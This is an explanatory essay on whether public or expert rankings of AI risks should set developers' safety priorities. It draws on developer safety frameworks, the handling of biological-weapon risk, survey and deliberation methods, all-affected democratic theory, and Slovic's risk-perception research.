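# Should public rankings of AI risks set the safety priorities of AI developers?

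## Who decides which AI risks get measured

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), look for dangers in them before and after release. They can't look for every danger, so they have to choose which ones to test for, what result is bad enough to delay a launch, and which protections to build first. Their own staff make most of these choices, with advice from outside specialists and within limits that California and the European Union have begun to set by law.

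The expert agenda is the list of AI risks that specialists and staff choose to work on, in the order they choose. A public ranking is an ordering of AI risks based on the answers of a representative sample, which is a group that researchers choose or weight to match a population on traits such as age, sex, income and region. The two orderings may differ. If they do, whether a developer should follow the public one, or give it any weight, depends partly on what "prioritise", "public", "expert" and "rank" mean, and people use all four words loosely.

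### What a developer does when it prioritises a risk

A developer that takes a risk seriously assigns staff to work on it. Anthropic, for instance, has advertised a post, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*, devoted solely to the dangers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Such staff build evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, and rerun them on new models. The developer may also set a capability threshold at which it must act, and prepare safeguards for models that reach it, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and tighter security around the model itself. Without any of this, a policy document can list a concern that nobody works on.

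Developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they track, the thresholds for those capabilities, and what they do when a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff track a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI lists its sources for choosing risks as its own research, academics, independent specialists, industry bodies, governments and the law. The list includes the general public only to the extent that governments and laws represent it.

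A risk threshold can delay a developer's research and releases. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded from tests and expert assessments that they could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level the company tracks, in its then-unreleased model Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, the company was keeping a significant number of Astra-related projects on hold until they met a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In November, OpenAI cited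 GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it lacked time to meet its safety standards, and it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow releases. No comparable mechanism for delaying work exists for a risk that nobody has written a test or threshold for.

### One risk followed through: biological weapons

Two developers have gone from worrying about the risk of biological weapons to having working safeguards against it, and they have published accounts of most of the steps.

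Specialists suspected that language models might help someone make a pathogen. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with Anthropic's staff probing its model in the first half of 2023. They started from threat models, which are explicit accounts of what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. A single alarming answer is seldom enough, because an attacker often needs many correct pieces of information in a row. The experts found that the model sometimes gave detailed, expert-level answers. Anthropic judged that the added danger was probably small but growing fairly fast, and that it might become real within two or three years.

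Expert sessions of that length are hard to repeat for every release, so developers next needed to turn the experts' knowledge into tests. Domain experts wrote evaluations for OpenAI that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it. Anthropic also ran a small controlled study of "uplift", which is how much better people do with a model than without one. It found that novices with the model did somewhat better, but that even their best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

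The test cannot determine whether that much help is tolerable, so developers set thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model past that threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that this can mean delaying the release, restricting who can use the model or switching off features.

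Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted before confirming that a model had crossed a risk threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that Anthropic began preparing a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, while its newest model still did not need them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under those protections without having determined whether the model required them. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user, as High in biology. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice the kind of help the threshold describes. Staff at both companies acted because they could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, so applying it required them to decide how to handle uncertainty as well as to measure what the model could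 do.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. The classifiers use extra computing power and occasionally block a legitimate question. Anthropic also started a bounty programme for people who find ways round them, and put more than 100 security controls in place to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. OpenAI trains its models to withhold step-by-step laboratory detail from ordinary users, and it may suspend an account or, in egregious cases, notify the police.

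A little over two years passed between the first expert sessions and the release of Opus 4. Anthropic designed the new deployment measures to address only the risk from CBRN weapons. Work on other risks is less advanced. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its way of assessing that risk as still in its early stages.

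### Which public, and which experts

A representative sample lets researchers estimate the views of people they never asked. Suppose people under 30 make up 20 per cent of a country's adults but only 10 per cent of those who answered a survey. Researchers can make the sample match the country on age by counting each younger person's answer 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2 times and each older person's 0.80 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.89 times. This weighting matches the sample to the country only on the traits researchers choose. If people who like filling in online surveys are also more comfortable with technology, weighting by age and region won't remove that bias. Chance also adds error. If 1,000 people are drawn at random and about half the population holds a view, the survey's estimate will fall within about three percentage points of the true share 19 times in 20.

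A poll of users covers only people who have chosen the product, so it leaves out a pensioner who has never used a chatbot but loses his savings to a voice-cloning scam. An open consultation collects replies from whoever chooses to respond, and organised groups respond more than most. Ten thousand replies may contain excellent ideas, but they don't reliably show how common each view is in the country.

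A deliberating panel may well be representative, since organisers usually draw its members by lot (sortition) so that they mirror a population. It differs from a poll because the members study the subject, question specialists and argue with each other before they decide. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe such a process as starting from a remit, which is the question the panel must settle, and a population on whose behalf it decides. The outcome is an estimate of what people would conclude if they had time to look into the matter, which can differ from what the same people would tell a pollster this week.

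The word "experts" also covers at least three groups with different knowledge. AI researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied how an epidemic spreads or how a fraud ring recruits. Risk specialists know a particular harm, or risk management in general, but may know little about how models work internally. Developers' own safety staff see unreleased models and unpublished test results, but they work for the company whose launches they may have to delay. OpenAI encountered this gap in knowledge when it tested its biology safeguards. Most people skilled at breaking AI defences could not judge whether an answer was dangerous, and most biologists had no experience of breaking the defences, so the company paired them for the most sophisticated tests.

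Even a large and varied group of experts is a selected one. Before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages, according to its submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The company chose these testers for their knowledge, and they do not represent the populations of those countries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Its 272 participants were a different mix, including risk managers from banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers and government policymakers. A poll of authors at a machine-learning conference would also survey "AI experts", but they would be a quite different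 group.

### Heard, weighted or binding

Suppose a representative sample of the public ranks AI-assisted scams as the top AI risk. People often argue about three separate questions as if they were one: whether a developer should hear this ranking, whether it should give the ranking weight, and whether the ranking should bind it.

If a ranking is only advisory, the developer reads it, perhaps replies in public, and then plans as it sees fit. OpenAI made this kind of commitment in 2023, when it agreed to consider and respond to a ranking by 1,000 Americans, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes. A ranking carries weight if it changes the plan by an amount known in advance. It might count for a quarter of the score staff use to order their next evaluations, or, if scams ranked first, the company might have to build an evaluation for them or publish its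 reasons for refusing. If the ranking is binding, the company must build the evaluation whether or not its staff agree.

Ovadya and colleagues set out a finer scale, from L0, where the company decides alone, to L5. At L1 a public process informs the company, which chooses the question and interprets the answer. At L2 the result takes effect by default, and the company can amend or veto it only by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. At L3 the company has no veto, provided the decision is feasible and within the remit. L4 and L5 concern who starts such a process and who writes its rules. On this scale, a ranking that supplies a quarter of a score would fall between L1 and L2. A company can also be at different levels for different decisions. For example, it might take advice on whether to release a model but accept a binding decision on how the model may try to persuade people.

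Levels L2 and above of the scale assume an output that someone can carry out as it stands, and a ranking doesn't quite meet that condition. "Scams first, pathogens second" doesn't specify how many engineers should work on scams, or whether pathogens should get nearly as many or a tenth of that number. A ranking can bind a developer only together with a rule that turns places into staff, tests or thresholds, and whoever writes that rule has a good part of the power to set priorities.

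### Worry, expected harm and action

One person can also rank the same risks in several ways without contradicting herself. She may order them by how much they worry her, by expected harm (the chance that something happens multiplied by the damage if it does), or by what she wants a particular developer to work on. For the last ranking, the relevant quantity is closer to avertable harm, the part of the expected harm that this developer could prevent. The figures below are invented, with damage in arbitrary units.

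| Risk | Place by worry | Chance in five years | Damage | Expected harm | Share the developer could prevent | Avertable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 1 | 50% | 120 | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Scams | 2 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Engineered pathogen | 3 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Job loss worries her most, perhaps because she can picture it. The pathogen has the largest expected harm, but scams rank first for action by this developer. Different figures would change these rankings, and a developer with a fixed budget would also want to divide the last column by the cost of prevention. A survey that asks only how concerned people are fills in the second column of the table, and someone has to supply the other columns before the results can be turned into a work plan.

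The MIT study separated several of these questions. Its experts estimated how likely each level of harm was, from negligible to catastrophic, across ten areas such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy. They made one set of estimates assuming that institutions carry on as they are, and another assuming that institutions make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The gap between the two is a rough measure of how much harm everyone could avert together, and a single company's share would be smaller. The experts separately rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. The researchers divided responsibility into the obligation to act, the skills and resources to do so, and the degree to which an actor helps to cause the harm. A separate question about responsibility lets a respondent rate job loss as the most serious risk on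 the list and still want the developer to spend nothing on it, because she expects her government to deal with it.

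## The arguments for and against public priorities

Survey answers about worry, harm or responsibility do not by themselves give a developer a reason to act. In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, sorted the arguments for involving the public in decisions about risk into three kinds. The normative argument is that leaving such decisions to specialists alone is undemocratic, even if the specialists decide well. The substantive argument concerns the quality of the decision, since lay people's judgements about risk may be as sound as experts', and sometimes sounder. The instrumental argument concerns the effects of involvement, chiefly that people regard the decision as more legitimate. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, use the same division in their account of how people with different interests should deliberate about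 risk.

Different evidence would undermine each kind of reason. If people are poor judges of which AI harms are likely, that would weaken the substantive case but perhaps not the normative one, just as citizens who misjudge the economy keep the vote. If a company's consultation left the public as suspicious as before, that would weaken only the instrumental case. The reasons also favour different methods. The search for better ideas favours consulting people with unusual knowledge, while the belief that people have a right to a hearing favours a sample that leaves nobody out.

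### Having a say in what affects you

The normative case usually starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about the value of democracy, that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. Applying the principle to AI requires two premises, that a developer's choice of which dangers to test for changes how much risk other people bear, and that people who bear a risk should have some influence over it. The first premise is hard to dispute. If a company has strong safeguards against biological weapons but only early methods for assessing manipulation, the people most exposed to manipulation bear more risk as a result.

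The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern wording in 1970. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts the awkward consequences he noticed almost immediately. People in one city would gain and lose the vote from one decision to the next. Those who pay more tax could claim more influence because tax decisions affect them more. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected his country so profoundly. The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepted such consequences, arguing in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

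Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, explains why it once made sense to limit an electorate by national borders. Neighbours had the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with each other, so it was useful for them to settle their common rules together. He imagines a closed country, something like Japan before Commodore Perry's arrival, where nothing the government does affects anyone outside, so the neighbours and the people affected are the same group. Once people can strongly affect others at a distance, nearness no longer identifies the people who should decide together.

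A national sample fits a global product badly because Americans make up only about 4 per cent of the world's people, and even a perfect sample of them leaves out most of the people whom a widely used model could harm. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful AI to follow what they call the will of humanity. They define the relevant public as the people affected, which for a local government means those it affects and for some AI systems means everyone. By this test, a ranking by 1,000 Americans, like the one OpenAI agreed to consider in 2023, covers only a fraction of the right public. Organisers could sample many countries, but they would have to decide whether to weight them equally or by population, which would give India about 3,500 times as much weight as Iceland.

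Future people can't answer a survey in any country. The nearest substitute is a passive form of influence described by Fung and Gray, in which decision makers must review how their choices affect people who have no vote. These omissions are a good reason not to treat a national ranking as final, but a weaker reason to prefer the expert agenda. Specialists may think harder about the next century than most survey respondents do, but nobody chose them to represent future people either.

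A representative sample also gives people equal weight even when a decision affects them unequally. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that gives people more voting weight the more a decision affects their interests. An illustrator whose trade is disappearing would then have more say on job loss than a retired judge. Under another rule, which they credit to Goodin and Tanasoca, everyone has the same total voting power and can divide it among decisions as they like. A survey could imitate this by giving each respondent 100 points to divide among the risks. The illustrator could put 80 of hers on job loss, and the organisers would not have to judge how badly AI had affected her.

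### A company is not a legislature

Someone could accept all of Goodin's argument and still deny that the public should have any say in how Anthropic assigns its staff. His principle determines who should vote on matters that ought to be settled by voting, and he leaves the choice of those matters to other principles. Fung and Gray note that he and Dahl both apply the principle only to governments. They summarize the political theorist Anna Stilz as objecting that churches, universities and corporations can legitimately govern themselves without being democracies. On this view, citizens who want AI companies to behave differently should act through their legislature, which has a far better claim to represent them than a survey of a thousand people.

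The reply is that many affected people have no legislature that can do the job. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the all-affected principle beyond governments, partly because a boardroom decision in one country can reach people everywhere while no single government can easily regulate the company. One of their cases is the Gates Foundation, a private body that chose which harm to fight. It gave about $100 million for HIV and AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. AIDS deaths fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some critics argue that the foundation's far higher pay had drawn doctors and other health workers away from primary care. People in Botswana had little opportunity to influence the foundation's choices.

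Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich, who use this case, accept that a foundation might not owe its beneficiaries a voice if they had already had a fair chance to shape the laws that govern it. The same condition can apply to AI developers. Europeans and Californians have some influence through the laws their representatives pass, and their claim to a separate say inside the company weakens as those laws cover more risks. People whose governments have no practical power over the developer have a stronger claim, but US national surveys leave them out.

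Laura Valentini, another contributor, thinks decision makers should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, but she denies that being affected is enough to give someone a share in the decision. If she is right, the all-affected principle supports a duty to hear the public, and perhaps to give its ranking some weight, but a further argument is needed to show that the ranking should bind the company.

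### Who may weigh one harm against another

Another argument for public priorities is that ranking risks requires value judgments. To rank job loss above or below mass poisoning, someone has to decide how many lost livelihoods are as bad as one death, and no laboratory result can settle that. A virologist knows more than a bus driver about how a pathogen spreads, but her training gives her no special authority on how much a death matters compared with ten years of unemployment. If developers let specialists set the priorities, they let the specialists' values decide a question on which everyone's values should count equally.

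One objection is that some people do reason better about values, because they notice inconsistencies or have thought about unfamiliar cases. Another is that regulators have long let experts settle value questions. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* describes Sheila Jasanoff's study of how governments identify chemicals that cause cancer. She found that West Germany left both the science and the value questions to expert panels, while the United States separated scientific evidence from political judgement most clearly and opened more of the process to the public. She also thought the American approach was the least likely to reach a conclusion. So expert control over value questions is workable and may be quicker.

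But workability does not show that the experts' values should prevail. The German panels also operated within a state whose citizens could vote the government out, while a company's advisers have no such link to the public. The argument gives developers a reason to make their trade-offs openly and find out what other people think of them, but it does not show that a majority's answer is correct. A majority can overlook harms that fall on few people. Stilz makes a related point about the Navajo, who may lack the votes to defend their interests within the much larger American public. If an AI system wrongly flags members of a small minority as fraudsters, that risk might come near the bottom of a national ranking, but the company would still have no right to ignore it. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would extend the vote to everyone affected but holds that, even in an ideal world,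 there should be limits on what people may vote about. For a developer, one such limit could be a set of minimum protections that no public ranking can remove.

### What specialists miss

The main substantive argument is that varied groups can solve problems better than groups of the ablest individuals. Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, takes it from a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, often called "diversity trumps ability". Under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best ones. Landemore uses "diversity" to mean differences in how people picture a problem and search for answers, which may accompany differences of sex, class or opinion but are not the same thing.

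*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) criticizes the theorem, but a small example in it shows the mechanism. Four possible plans, A, B, C and D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The ablest solver can improve A to B and C to D, but can't improve B. A weaker solver can't improve A or C, but can improve B to C. If each starts from every plan in turn, the ablest finishes with an average value of 0.75 and the weaker one with about 0.69. Ten copies of the ablest solver do no better than one, because all ten get stuck at B. The two solvers together can go from A to B to C to D, so they always find the best plan.

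Landemore's own example is a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, where muggers kept attacking people on a dark bridge. The police concentrated on catching or deterring muggers, because that was the part of the problem they knew. They first parked a car nearby in the evenings, but the muggings resumed whenever it left. A resident suggested lights, but a technician warned that a high-voltage system under the bridge made electric lighting difficult. Someone else suggested solar lamps, and when the city's accountant objected to the cost, another participant proposed asking for federal stimulus money. The city put up three lamps for $40,000, and Landemore had heard of no further muggings there by November 2010.

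AI developers could have similar blind spots. A biosecurity specialist is unlikely to notice that a widower has stopped seeing his friends since he started talking to a chatbot every evening, but the widower's daughter or home carer may. However, the theorem's conditions are demanding. Every solver must be reasonably competent, and in Romaniega's formal statement no solver ever makes a plan worse. The solvers must also agree on which plans are better and recognise the best plan when they reach it. Romaniega objects that these assumptions come close to guaranteeing the conclusion. In his analysis, the result depends on having someone who can make progress where the others are stuck. Under assumptions he considers more realistic, ability matters more than diversity, though he does not deny that diversity is useful. Landemore calls her argument "purely a priori" and acknowledges that real democracies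 may not meet its conditions.

The requirement of agreed goals is a problem for advocates of public rankings. Landemore's residents all wanted a safer bridge, and she warns that a diversity of ultimate goals would have harmed their search. But the argument from value judgements starts from the fact that people disagree about which harms are worse, so an advocate can't use it and the argument from diversity for the same task. Varied groups that share a goal may help to find risks and ways of reducing them, but Hong and Page's result gives no reason to think that they will correctly judge how much unemployment is as bad as a death.

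The mechanism also depends on people hearing each other. In an ordinary survey, the carer and the bank clerk answer separately, and neither learns anything from the other. If they choose from a closed list of risks that the researchers wrote, they can't mention any the researchers forgot. Landemore's argument therefore fits a deliberating panel much better than a poll.

The argument may not favour a representative sample even for the panel. She prefers random selection because a parliament can't know which problems it will face, so it can't know whose way of thinking it will need. She concedes that if it could predict the problems, it should include extra people with the relevant perspectives. A developer asking about scams already knows a good deal about the problem, so it would probably learn more from fifty fraud victims, bank clerks and police officers than from fifty people chosen at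 random. The random group would still be useful for problems nobody had thought to ask about.

### Ignorance, and dangers that have never happened

The simplest argument against public priorities is that most people know too little to set them. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a general version of this view in politics. He compares an ignorant electorate to a jury that convicts a defendant without following the evidence. Just as the defendant has a right to a competent jury, he argues, people who must live with political decisions have a right to competent decision makers. He therefore takes seriously the idea of epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge. In the case of AI, a respondent may not know whether a chatbot can help someone grow a virus, or whether a filter can stop it. Adding up the answers of thousands of people who share that ignorance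 won't remove it.

Sometimes adding up answers does help, and a short piece of mathematics shows when. Landemore notes that Hong and Page have a separate result for predictions. It says that the squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses:

(group average − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − group average)²

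Suppose the true chance of some harm is 2 per cent. If three people guess 0, 1 and 5 per cent, their average is exactly right because their mistakes cancel out. If they guess 10, 20 and 30 per cent, their average is 18 percentage points too high. Averaging many people's guesses reduces scattered mistakes but not shared ones, and shared mistakes are likely if everyone has seen the same films or news stories about AI. Specialists who trained together and read each other's papers may share mistakes too, but an outsider with a different view can correct them only if she also knows something they don't.

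One answer to Brennan is to make the participants more competent. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (2020) defends representative government partly by arguing that well-designed institutions can produce especially competent policymakers, both through how they select people and how they treat them once selected. A deliberating panel applies the second method to people chosen by lot, but this makes them less like the public they came from. The answer does not help defend ordinary polls, which do nothing to make respondents more competent.

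People may overlook rare or novel dangers that have no victims yet, and psychologists have found that lay judgements of risk depend on much more than the expected number of deaths. The method of counting can make this worse. Suppose that, of 1,000 respondents ranking four risks, 400 put job loss first, 350 scams and 250 loss of privacy, while all 1,000 put engineered pathogens second. Pathogens come last if the risks are ranked by share of first places, since they have none. They come first by average place, because each of the other risks is third or fourth for most respondents. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which rule should turn many people's preferences into one decision.

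Experts also have little evidence about these risks. When Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards, neither company had established that its model needed them. An expert's probability for an event that has never happened is a reasoned guess about the steps that would lead to it. It is still usually better than a layperson's guess, because the expert knows which steps are difficult. That is a reason to let specialists estimate the probabilities, but not a reason to let them decide how much protection a small chance of catastrophe deserves.

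### Trust and participation-washing

Fiorino's instrumental reason appeals to companies because people may more readily accept a decision they helped to make, and a developer that ignores public concerns may face boycotts, lawsuits or hostile laws. In his 1989 review, Fiorino cited attempts to find sites for hazardous waste facilities in the United States that had stalled amid intense local opposition.

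But involving people doesn't reliably calm them. The review also covers Dorothy Nelkin's study of two disputes, over a nuclear power plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's Logan airport. Bringing in experts clarified some technical choices, but the experts' disagreements led to political activity, and people trusted the experts who supported their own side. Robert Reich favoured public deliberation but expected that it might create controversy. Controversy is sometimes useful, since a developer may learn of an objection while it can still change course. But a company that consults people only to gain their goodwill has a reason to stop as soon as they disagree.

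A deeper problem is that a company can gain undeserved trust through participation-washing, which means presenting something as public involvement when it gives participants no real influence. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of this and distinguishes three forms of participation. In participation as work, people supply data or labour, often without knowing or being paid, as when someone trains an image classifier by proving to a website that they are human. In participation as consultation, an organisation asks people for their views in a short project and then continues on its own. Participation as justice requires a long partnership in which both sides benefit and share knowledge. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that, in participation as justice, communities help decide whether a system should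 exist. It also compares the three forms with Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", which grades involvement by how much power citizens gain.

Under this scheme, a one-off public ranking is consultation, however good its sample. Sloane and colleagues describe how consultation can become a formality. As cities began to require participation workshops before approving building projects, some workshops turned into performances whose results the experts ignored. Fiorino similarly reports that American public agencies often used citizen participation to serve their own ends without handing over any power. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American firms also brought office workers into the design of office technology. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), this improved the products but was very unlikely to empower the people who helped. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*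 (2024) cites earlier warnings that companies may co-opt participatory work and that people may mistake being included for taking part.

A survey is tempting for AI developers because it costs far less than a team that builds and runs evaluations for years, and it can produce a favourable headline within a week. But this doesn't show that consultation is worthless. Sloane and colleagues accept it where a long partnership isn't feasible, provided that organisers design it for the particular setting and hear from the right people.

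Outsiders can look for signs that a ranking was more than publicity. The company could state in advance what it would do if the public ranked scams or job loss first, let an independent body write the questions, and publish the result even if it was embarrassing. Later it could show which tests, staffing or release decisions had changed. The evidence is clearest when the public and the company disagree. If the public's top risk is one the company already works on, the company can claim to have listened without changing anything, and nobody can tell whether it would have changed its priorities if the public had disagreed.

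### Letting the public weigh and experts estimate

In a middle position, specialists estimate how likely each harm is, how large it would be and how much of it the developer could prevent, while the public judges how much each kind of harm matters. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly separated risk assessment, done by scientists, from risk management, in which officials brought social values into the decision. *Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) proposes a less strict division, in which the people who take part should be those who can contribute the relevant knowledge and values.

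The following figures are invented, and the risks and values differ from those in the earlier table. Overreliance means depending on an AI system more than its reliability or the user's own interest warrants. Mass-casualty misuse means using a model to help kill many people. For each risk, experts supply the chance, the loss in arbitrary units and the share that the developer can avert. The public accepts the experts' figures for the chance and the avertable share, but considers job loss twice as important as their loss figure implies.

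| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected harm | Public's weight | Weighted harm | Share the developer can avert | Weighted avertable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Overreliance | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 1 | 7.5 | 40% | 3 |
| Mass-casualty misuse | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Misuse ranks first on expected harm alone, with a score of 20. Doubling the weight on job loss raises its score from 12 to 24 and puts it first. But the developer can avert only 5 per cent of job loss, so its score for action is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, while misuse scores 20 × 0.5 = 10. The public would have to give job loss nearly 17 times its original weight before it overtook misuse on the developer's list. Overreliance would need only about 3.3 times its original weight. Public values can therefore change the order, but they have most effect on risks the developer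 can reduce. The score of 24 is still useful to a government, which can retrain workers or change taxes and benefits.

To obtain weights for this calculation, researchers have to ask the public how bad each outcome would be if it happened. A question about worry mixes severity with likelihood, and probably with how much people trust the company. Suppose people give job loss a double weight because they think it very likely. The experts' figure of 0.6 already accounts for likelihood, so the calculation would count it twice.

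The more fundamental objection is that facts and values don't separate this neatly. Harvey Brooks, whose work Fiorino reviews, held that technical policy disputes are "inherently value-laden" and that people can resolve them only through continuing discussion between experts and generalists. Whoever chose the losses of 1,000 for misuse and 20 for unemployment in the invented table had already compared deaths with lost jobs, though the figures look like expert findings. The 50 per cent in the misuse row depends on how many legitimate biology questions the company is willing to block, which is partly a judgement about what scientists and students are owed. The list of risks also involves a choice, because splitting job loss into five occupations would lower each one's rank.

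Uncertain probabilities raise the same problem. Suppose specialists can say only that the chance of misuse lies between 0.5 and 5 per cent. The avertable harm from misuse then lies between 2.5 and 25, compared with 3 for overreliance, so either risk could rank first. Choosing a figure from that range means deciding how cautious to be, which expertise in biology doesn't settle.

The Environmental Protection Agency responded to such problems by publishing guidelines for making assumptions and by opening the assumptions and uncertainties to public scrutiny. A developer could similarly recalculate its ranking across the range of figures that specialists find plausible. In the example, job loss stays last throughout the range, even with the public's double weight, so nobody needs to settle the exact chance of misuse to conclude that job loss should rank last. The order of misuse and overreliance,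 however, depends on how cautious the company should be. For such cases, Brooks suggested combining a lay jury with a citizens' commission, so that ordinary people could study the issue and question experts without pressure from lobbyists or the media. He would have used it only when "appeal from the experts becomes necessary".

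## What regulators learned from asking the public to rank risks

In the 1970s, psychologists and regulators began comparing how the public and experts ranked dangers such as reactors, pesticides and waste dumps. They had the same dispute that now arises over AI, about whether a public that disagrees with experts is mistaken or cares about different things.

### Thirty hazards, four groups

In the late 1970s the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Three groups were lay people: members of the League of Women Voters, students, and business people from a society called the Active Club. The fourth group were experts on risk. As *Rating the Risks* describes, each person ranked the hazards, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others relative to it. A score of 12 meant 20 per cent riskier and 200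 meant 20 times as risky, so the scores showed how much riskier people thought one hazard was than another, as well as the order.

All three lay groups thought motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns very risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football fairly safe. The experts saw more risk than the lay groups did in electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays, and much less in police work, mountain climbing and nuclear power. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest, but the Active Club ranked it eighth, so a survey of the Active Club alone would have found a smaller gap between lay and expert rankings. None of the three lay groups was a representative sample.

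The experts seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing, which is what Slovic's team concluded. The team found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards, and the experts' risk scores followed them very closely. The lay scores followed them only moderately.

The lay view of nuclear power partly reflected how many deaths people expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same decade, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in the coming year. The figures aren't quite comparable, since prompt deaths leave out cancers that appear years later. Expectations of disaster played only a small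 role in how people saw most of the other hazards, so they could not explain the whole pattern.

The team therefore asked everyone to rate the hazards on nine characteristics, such as whether people face the danger voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all nine. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from how much they dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to kill, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. The experts' risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

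Many of the nine ratings rose and fell together. For instance, people usually rate the hazards they face by choice as familiar and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine to two. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) popularized the names "dread risk" and "unknown risk" for dimensions of this kind. A hazard is high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It is high on unknown risk if they see it as new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. These correlations don't show whether people call a hazard risky because they dread it or say they dread it because they already think it risky.

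The disagreement between the public and experts has lasted. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that surveys in the United States and elsewhere have consistently found the public more worried about nuclear power and nuclear waste than about medical X-rays or radon, a natural radioactive gas. Most radiation experts rate the nuclear industry's risks lower than the public does, and those of X-rays and radon higher. Since all four involve radiation, people can't be reacting to radiation alone, and Slovic thinks trust is one of the other things that matter.

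### Mistakes or values

Legal scholars disagreed about how far regulators should respect this lay ranking. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in 1993 that public alarm helped push American agencies into spending heavily on small risks. He wanted a small corps of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across the agencies. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, also blames faulty judgement, arguing that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect things that do. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed giving the decisions to politically insulated experts who would weigh costs against benefits.

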